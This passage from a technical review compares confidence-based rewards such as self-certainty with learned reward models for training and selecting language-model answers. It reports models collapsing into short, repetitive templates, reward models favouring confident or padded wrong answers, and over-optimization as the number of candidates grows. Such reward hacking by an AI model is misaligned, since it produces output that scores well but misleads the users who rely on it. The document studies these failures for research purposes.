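In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments on programming. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 problems, with 16 samples per problem, a limit of 8,192 tokens and no KL penalty. They compared a reward for programs that passed the tests with four confidence rewards: self-certainty, negative entropy, average log-probability and the gap between the top two token probabilities.

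| | Early in training | Confidence rewards, step 100 | Correctness reward, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | about 7,300 | 731–1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |
| Density of reasoning words | 12.5 | 4.2–5.3 | 11.4 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 30.6–36.2 | 24.5 |

With all four confidence rewards, answers became much shorter and more repetitive. Accuracy rose at first. With the entropy reward, it reached 16.6% on LiveCodeBench at step 30, compared with 15.4% at step 100 with the correctness reward. Accuracy then fell furthest with the self-certainty reward, to 9.3% by step 200.

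Training didn't always end with short answers. In an appendix, Jin and colleagues report that three of the four rewards, all except self-certainty, led to answers of about 8,000 tokens or more, close to the limit, by steps 150 to 170. They don't reconcile this with the lengths at step 100, so it is unclear whether the answers shrank and then grew or whether the figures come from different runs. With 8 or 12 samples per problem instead of 16, the same three rewards produced short answers. A reward based on an average can evidently lead to either extreme, which fits the finding that average log-probability can favor both very short and very long candidates.

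Training also made confidence less useful for telling good programs from bad ones. Training on self-certainty raised the scores of both correct and incorrect solutions, and the gap between them was smaller than in the model trained on correctness. Zhao and colleagues had found the opposite in mathematics, where self-certainty separated correct from incorrect answers best in the INTUITOR model. The difference may come from how long the models had been trained, since the model in the programming study had already collapsed when Jin and colleagues measured it.

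In a repeat of the comparison with a 16,384-token limit, the best confidence reward reached 14.5% on LiveCodeBench, while a reward assigned at random reached 15.2%. For this model, rewarding confidence seems to have given no benefit beyond that of random rewards.

### Why self-certainty failed quickly in one study and slowly in another

Self-certainty averages over tokens, so it has no built-in preference for short answers. Training on it made Qwen2.5-3B's answers longer in the INTUITOR experiments. It is therefore unclear why it drastically shortened programs, especially since self-certainty declined only slowly in He and colleagues' work.

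What the model wrote before this training may partly explain the result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is a reasoning model, and in most of its 7,300 tokens it tries ideas and goes back over them. Token confidence drops at words such as "Wait", so cutting those passages should raise the average. The density of reasoning words did fall by more than half. He and colleagues started from a base model without reasoning training, which probably produced less hesitation to cut. This is an inference, because neither group measured how much the lost passages contributed to the score.

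The training settings differed too. He et al. tuned them for each reward, while Jin et al. used one set for all. In some of Jin et al.'s variations, answers trained on self-certainty shortened more slowly. With 8 or 12 samples per problem, they still had 3,000 to 3,200 tokens after 70 to 80 updates, whereas with 16 they had under 1,000 by step 90. A KL penalty helped a little, leaving about 1,460 tokens at step 80.

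The best evidence suggests that the difference comes from the starting model. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained several models on MATH with self-certainty alone. Accuracy on GSM8K fell to zero for all three sizes of Qwen2.5 they tried, from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the model that He and colleagues had used, accuracy peaked at 76.0% and was still 61.5% after 200 updates. Size alone can't explain the difference, since the largest Qwen2.5 model collapsed soonest, by step 100. These runs used mathematics problems, so fast collapse isn't limited to code.

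Jin and colleagues saw something similar with Qwen3-4B. When trained on self-certainty, the model kept its answers longer than it did with some of the other confidence rewards. It scored 41.5% on one version of LiveCodeBench, compared with 34.6% when trained on the correctness reward. On a newer version, the two rewards led to nearly equal scores, 26.3% and 26.5%. The code-specialized Qwen2.5 7B model's answers became shorter, much as the smallest model's had.

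In these two studies, self-certainty held up better in Qwen3 models than in Qwen2.5 models and their derivatives. This agrees with He and colleagues' view that the starting model largely determines when collapse happens. The studies don't show which property of the models matters, since the two families differ in their training data and much else, and most of the comparisons rest on single runs.

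### Templates of 100 tokens, and whether agreement prevents them

Joarder and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with self-certainty as the only reward, and the model collapsed. Its average answer shrank from about 990 tokens to about 100. By step 60, the entropy of its next-token distribution had fallen from 2.4 nats to 0.08, so the model gave nearly all the probability to a single token at each position.

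The answers followed a fixed template. For a question about the ages of a family, the model wrote that it would work systematically and that the first step was to determine the brother's age, then repeated that step and stopped without calculating anything. Answers to other questions differed in little more than the quantity named. The template is short, repetitive and generic, and it scores high on self-certainty because each word follows predictably from the last. This doesn't mean the original model would often sample such an answer, or that selecting by self-certainty would pick it if the model did.

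The timing may also explain why Zhao and colleagues saw no collapse with INTUITOR. They made two passes through 7,500 problems at 128 problems per update, or about 117 updates. Joarder and colleagues used nearly the same batch size, and their Qwen2.5-3B run still scored 73.3% on GSM8K at step 160 before later falling to zero. INTUITOR might therefore also have collapsed with longer training.

To prevent the templates, Joarder and colleagues added a second reward, the share of samples for the same problem that reach the same final answer. An answer that never states a result gets none of this reward. They normalized the two rewards separately before averaging them. When they instead added the raw scores before normalizing, self-certainty had ten to twenty times as much influence on the updates because its values varied more.

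They also tried a penalty called KL-Cov, which restrains the tokens that reduce entropy fastest. For each token i, with log-probability $\log p_i$ and the advantage $A_i$ of the answer it belongs to, it computes

$$\big(\log p_i-\overline{\log p}\big)\,\big(A_i-\bar A\big),$$

where the bars mark averages over the batch. The value is high for a token that is already probable and belongs to a high-scoring answer, where another push would make the model still more certain. It is also high for an improbable token in a low-scoring answer. KL-Cov takes the top 2% of tokens and penalizes any change in their probabilities.

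The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The agreement-only run ended at step 280.

| Reward | Peak | Step 160 | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 74.9% | 74.9% | 73.2% |
| Self-certainty | 72.9% | 22.4% | 0.0% |
| Agreement | 75.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Self-certainty and agreement | 73.2% | 69.5% | 1.1% |
| Self-certainty and agreement, with KL-Cov | 73.0% | 68.3% | 64.9% |

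Adding agreement to the reward delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Accuracy was still 56.6% at step 240, but twenty updates later it was 1.1%. The combined reward did better on Qwen2.5-3B, where accuracy on GSM8K held at 80.4% through step 340, though accuracy on MATH500 fell from 64.6% to 47.4%.

Training on agreement alone failed in the opposite way from training on self-certainty. Between steps 120 and 140, accuracy dropped from 71.8% to zero as the model moved to long answers that ended in the same wrong result. Combining a confidence score with a vote may therefore not fix the score, at least in training, because both can be high when the model is consistently wrong.

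Only the version with KL-Cov lasted the full 340 updates on the smaller model. Without the agreement reward, a run with self-certainty and KL-Cov also fell below 1% after step 200. Combining all three prevented collapse for as long as Joarder and colleagues ran it, but each result is a single run, and they don't claim that the combination rules out collapse. The agreement reward also needs final answers that a program can compare. They describe how it might extend to open-ended text by grouping answers with the same meaning, but they tested it only on models trained on mathematics problems.

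## How these biases compare with those of reward models

Confidence scores and reward models are both imperfect proxies for quality. The errors of confidence scores come from the generating model's own distribution, while those of reward models usually come from people's choices between pairs of answers.

### What reward models learn from raters

To train a reward model on such choices, developers usually assume that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

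$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

and adjust r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Any feature that predicts the choices raises the score, whether or not it makes an answer better. Only differences between answers to the same prompt matter, so the choices don't determine how scores should compare across prompts.

Even experts' choices depend partly on presentation. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analyzed 5,168 comparisons in which clinicians picked the better of two answers to a medical question and rated both on several criteria. They measured how well different features predicted the choice, on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). Differences in accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551. Differences in length, clarity and completeness scored slightly higher, at 0.588, and all the features together scored 0.731.

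Clarity and completeness are merits, so this isn't all bias, and the two groups of features overlap considerably. Clinicians rarely chose an answer they had rated less accurate than the other (2.1% of comparisons). But in 39% the chosen answer was no more accurate than the rejected one, so something else must have decided the choice. Chosen answers also tended to be longer. A reward model trained on such choices would learn to give higher scores for these features as well as for accuracy.

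### Length bias in older and newer reward models

Early reward models favored long answers. In 2024, Singhal and colleagues showed that the answers people prefer in training data tend to be longer, and that reward models learn this pattern. When they balanced the data by length, the correlation between reward and length on one dataset changed from 0.72 to −0.13, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026). The reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, where chance is 50%, so it had apparently learned little besides length.

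Newer reward models can have the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on GSM8K problems. For each problem, they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). A reward model that ignored length would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer was padded.

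The oldest of the five reward models, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance at picking an ordinary correct answer over a wrong one, but it usually picked the correct answer when that answer was padded. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity, and they seem to have overcorrected. It's reasonable for a reward model to penalize padding, but not so heavily that it prefers a wrong answer.

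Lamparth and colleagues measured length bias directly in best-of-n selection. They sampled 64 answers to each prompt from a small Llama model and computed the correlation between reward and length within each prompt's answers. On everyday requests from AlpacaEval, the correlation averaged 0.17 with the DeBERTa model, between 0.07 and 0.13 with three newer reward models, and −0.06 with a fourth. On GSM8K, it averaged 0.30 with DeBERTa and between −0.02 and 0.03 with the others. These correlations don't control for correctness, so they can differ in sign from the padding test. For current reward models, the direction of the length bias depends on the model and the task, and the bias is often small.

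### Confident wording and formatting

All five reward models preferred confident wording. Fein and colleagues added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. A good reward model should lower a correct answer's score only slightly for this, if at all, and should score a wrong answer higher when it is hedged than when it is stated as fact. Every model scored wrong answers significantly higher when they were stated as fact. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one wasn't, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

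Formatting can have a similar effect. RM-Bench, a 2025 test of reward models, includes pairs in which the worse answer has the more appealing length or layout. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the model with the best overall score chose correctly in 89.0% of pairs where style favored the better answer, but in 46.6%, below chance, where style favored the worse one.

Confidence scores may favor assertive answers too, because they dropped at words like "Wait" in the chains Mallappa studied. It is unclear whether they also penalize a polite "I'm not entirely sure", since a model that often writes this phrase may predict it with high confidence. The edited pairs Fein and colleagues used would be a good test, because the generating model can also score text it didn't write.

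Reward models can also respond to properties of a text that are related to its likelihood. Fein and colleagues found that reward models score answers higher or lower depending on how closely the answers resemble the writing of particular language models. Reward models therefore aren't completely separate from selectors that use likelihood or self-certainty, even when they have no access to the generator's probabilities.

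### What happens as the number of candidates grows

A score whose only flaw is random error still helps select better answers. If each score is the true quality plus a random error of the same size, and both are normally distributed, the expected quality of the best-scoring answer rises with every extra candidate, though more slowly than its score. Quality falls only if the errors are especially large among the top-scoring answers.

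Suppose that 1% of the samples have a quality three standard deviations below that of an average ordinary answer but always get the highest scores. The other samples have the random errors just described.

| Candidates | Chance that a very bad answer wins | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.03 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.58 |
| 8 | 8% | 0.70 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.62 |
| 64 | 47% | −0.55 |

Best-of-8 is a clear improvement over one sample, and best-of-64 is clearly worse. The calculation applies to any selector. The very bad answers might be confident fabrications for a reward model and repetitive loops for average log-probability.

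Researchers call this decline over-optimization when the score comes from a reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that as training moved a model further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, true quality rose up to a certain distance and then fell. Lamparth and colleagues also describe a more recent experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, in which a weak language model graded answers against a list of criteria and those grades served as the reward. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that a panel of stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65%.

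Kang and colleagues claim that self-certainty scales with the number of candidates as well as reward models do, with much less computation. Its accuracy kept rising up to 64 candidates in their tests, but that doesn't rule out a decline with more candidates.

Selection by total log-probability is known to move toward the mode, which is often an empty answer. With a reward model, selection moves toward the highest-scoring text that the generator can produce. Nobody can compute that text directly, so the reward model's worst flaws may appear only once someone selects or trains hard enough.

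### Are the two kinds of selector mirror images?

Early reward models favor long answers and total log-probability favors short ones, but this contrast does not extend to most other selectors of either kind.

| | Reward model | Score from the generator's own probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Source of error | Raters' preferences and what the reward model wrongly infers from them | The generator's distribution, which gives high probability to typical and repeated text |
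| Length | Older models favor long answers; newer ones vary | Total log-probability favors short answers, the average can favor either, and lowest group confidence favors short chains |
| Style | Direct claims and attractive formatting | Predictable wording and probably few visible doubts |
| More candidates | Quality can rise and then fall | Perplexity stops helping early in some tests; self-certainty still gained slightly at 64 |
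| Cost of finding the bias | Edited pairs or graded answers, plus tests with each generator | Length and repetition are almost free to check, but every new generator needs its own test |

The biases of likelihood scores are easier to predict than those of reward models because some follow from the formula. For example, total log-likelihood tends to be higher for short answers. A reward model's biases depend on its training data, so two models with the same design can have opposite biases, and only tests can reveal them.

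Benchmarks usually score a reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such benchmark can show whether correcting a bias will improve the final output, because a correction that helps with one generator can do harm with another. They recommend using the corrected reward model with at least two generators and measuring length, stated confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in the results. This test is harder with a confidence score, because changing the generator changes both the candidates and the scorer.

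The comparison in the table is indirect because most of its entries come from experiments on only one kind of selector. Kang and colleagues compared self-certainty with reward models, but the accuracies don't show whether the chosen answers differed in length or format. *ModeX* uses perplexity and a reward model as baselines on the same summarization, programming and mathematics tasks, with 16 samples for the reward model. A direct test would give both kinds of selector the same candidates and record the length, layout, hedging and correctness of each choice. The sets of 64 answers that Lamparth and colleagues generated would suit this test well.

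### Can one selector check the other?

If the two kinds of selector make different mistakes, a developer might use one to catch the errors of the other. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, show why the results of such a check can be misleading. They study a general language model p and an aligned version q, which developers have trained to earn a high reward without moving too far from p. If this training reaches its optimum, the standard result for a reward with a KL penalty gives, in logarithms,

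$$\log q(y)=\log p(y)+\frac{r(y)}{\beta}-\log Z,$$

where β is the strength of the penalty and the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

Now take a large set of texts sampled from q. The average of log q(y) will almost certainly be close to a fixed value, minus the entropy of q. It follows that

$$\text{average of }\log p(y)+\frac{\text{average of }r(y)}{\beta}\approx\text{constant}.$$

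Among such sets, those with a higher average reward therefore have a lower average log-likelihood under the general model, where both averages are over texts, not tokens. The relation doesn't hold for single texts, because log q(y) varies between texts. Here is an invented example with β = 1 and two sets of two texts each.

| | log p | Reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1, text A | −30 | 1 | −29 |
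| Set 1, text B | −14 | 3 | −11 |
| Set 1, average | −22 | 2 | −20 |
| Set 2, text C | −34 | 3 | −31 |
| Set 2, text D | −14 | 5 | −9 |
| Set 2, average | −24 | 4 | −20 |

Within each set, more probable text has a higher reward. But the set with the higher average reward has the lower average log-probability, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

Tan and colleagues found the same reversal with a Llama 2 model and its aligned version. They generated 50,000 answers using 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature, then resampled them into large sets. Average reward and average log-likelihood had a correlation of −0.93 across the sets, although the rank correlation between reward and log-likelihood was +0.38 across individual texts.

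The trade-off thus doesn't mean that a reward model and a likelihood score will disagree about the candidates for one prompt. The positive correlation doesn't show whether they will, because it pools answers to different prompts. The trade-off does show that a fall in average likelihood isn't a sign that the reward model is being fooled. A developer who changes the sampling settings and sees reward rise and likelihood fall may only have moved along the line that the theory predicts.

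In best-of-n, Z is the same for every candidate answer to a given prompt, so the equation implies that ranking candidates by the aligned model's own log-probability is the same as ranking them by log p(y) + r(y)/β. The aligned model's likelihood already includes the reward it was trained on. Agreement between the reward model and this likelihood is therefore weaker evidence for a candidate than it seems, because both may reflect the same error. Likelihood under the general model would be a more independent check, although it still favors generic text. Real training only approximates the optimum, so the overlap will be smaller in practice.

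Using a reward model as an independent check on likelihood can catch only the errors that the two scores don't share. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit in which one of the newer reward models favored answers with triple spaces between words. Such spacing is improbable, so it would probably lower an answer's likelihood score. A reward model, in turn, may well give a low score to a repetitive loop that has a high average log-probability. But if both scores favor direct claims over hedged ones, a wrong answer stated without hedging can score well on both.

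### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Developers who find that a reward model favors a certain feature often subtract that feature's contribution from the score. Lamparth and colleagues show that this can make the output worse in another way, which they call reward bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps using a recent reward model and subtracted λ points of reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. The table shows averages over four runs for each setting.

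| | No length penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |
| Average confidence stated by the model | 80% | 84% |

The length penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate on open questions. Training without the penalty barely changed accuracy or stated confidence, so the penalty was responsible. Lamparth and colleagues argue that uncertain answers tend to be longer because they contain hedges, so penalizing length pushes the model toward confident wording, which the reward model already scored higher.

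This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a preference for confident wording doesn't by itself explain why accuracy fell by 15 points when stated confidence rose by only four. The 95% interval for the lower accuracy is also wide, from 29% to 52%, and the experiment used only one generator and one reward model.

A correction can also fail to remove the bias it targets. Lamparth and colleagues tested a method by Zeyu Huang and colleagues that fits a curve to reward as a function of length across many prompts, then subtracts it from the reward. On AlpacaEval, this reduced the average size of the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-64 compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the average size of the correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. With one reward model, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

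The likely reason is that the overall relation mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers. Suppose reward rises by 0.3 points per 100 tokens across all prompts, but by only 0.1 among answers to the same prompt. Subtracting 0.3 per 100 tokens then leaves a bias of 0.2 toward short answers. All four newer reward models favored shorter answers on AlpacaEval after this correction. Fein and colleagues' correction compares long and short answers to the same question, and brought the correlation closer to zero with all five reward models. With four of the five, the answers chosen after their correction beat those chosen before it slightly more than half the time on AlpacaEval.

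The same mistake is possible with confidence scores, unless the correction compares answers to the same problem, as Mallappa's did.

Whether removing length from a confidence score strengthens another bias depends on how the two biases were combined. Suppose that hesitant answers tend to be longer, with a correlation of 0.5, and that a score penalizes hesitation and length equally. Under a normal distribution, the highest-scoring of 16 candidates will have about 1.5 standard deviations less hesitation than average. Removing everything that length predicts from the score leaves this figure unchanged. If the score instead penalizes hesitation but rewards length equally, the two preferences partly cancel, and the chosen answer has only about 0.9 standard deviations less hesitation than average. Removing length then raises this to 1.5.

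By this reasoning, the risk is greater for average log-probability, where it favors long answers, than for lowest group confidence, which favors short chains. The example assumes that both scores already penalize hesitation, and it does not measure the size of the effect in real models. The effect should be weaker in best-of-n, which leaves the model unchanged, than in training. A developer could measure it by counting hedges and reflection words in the selected answers before and after the correction.
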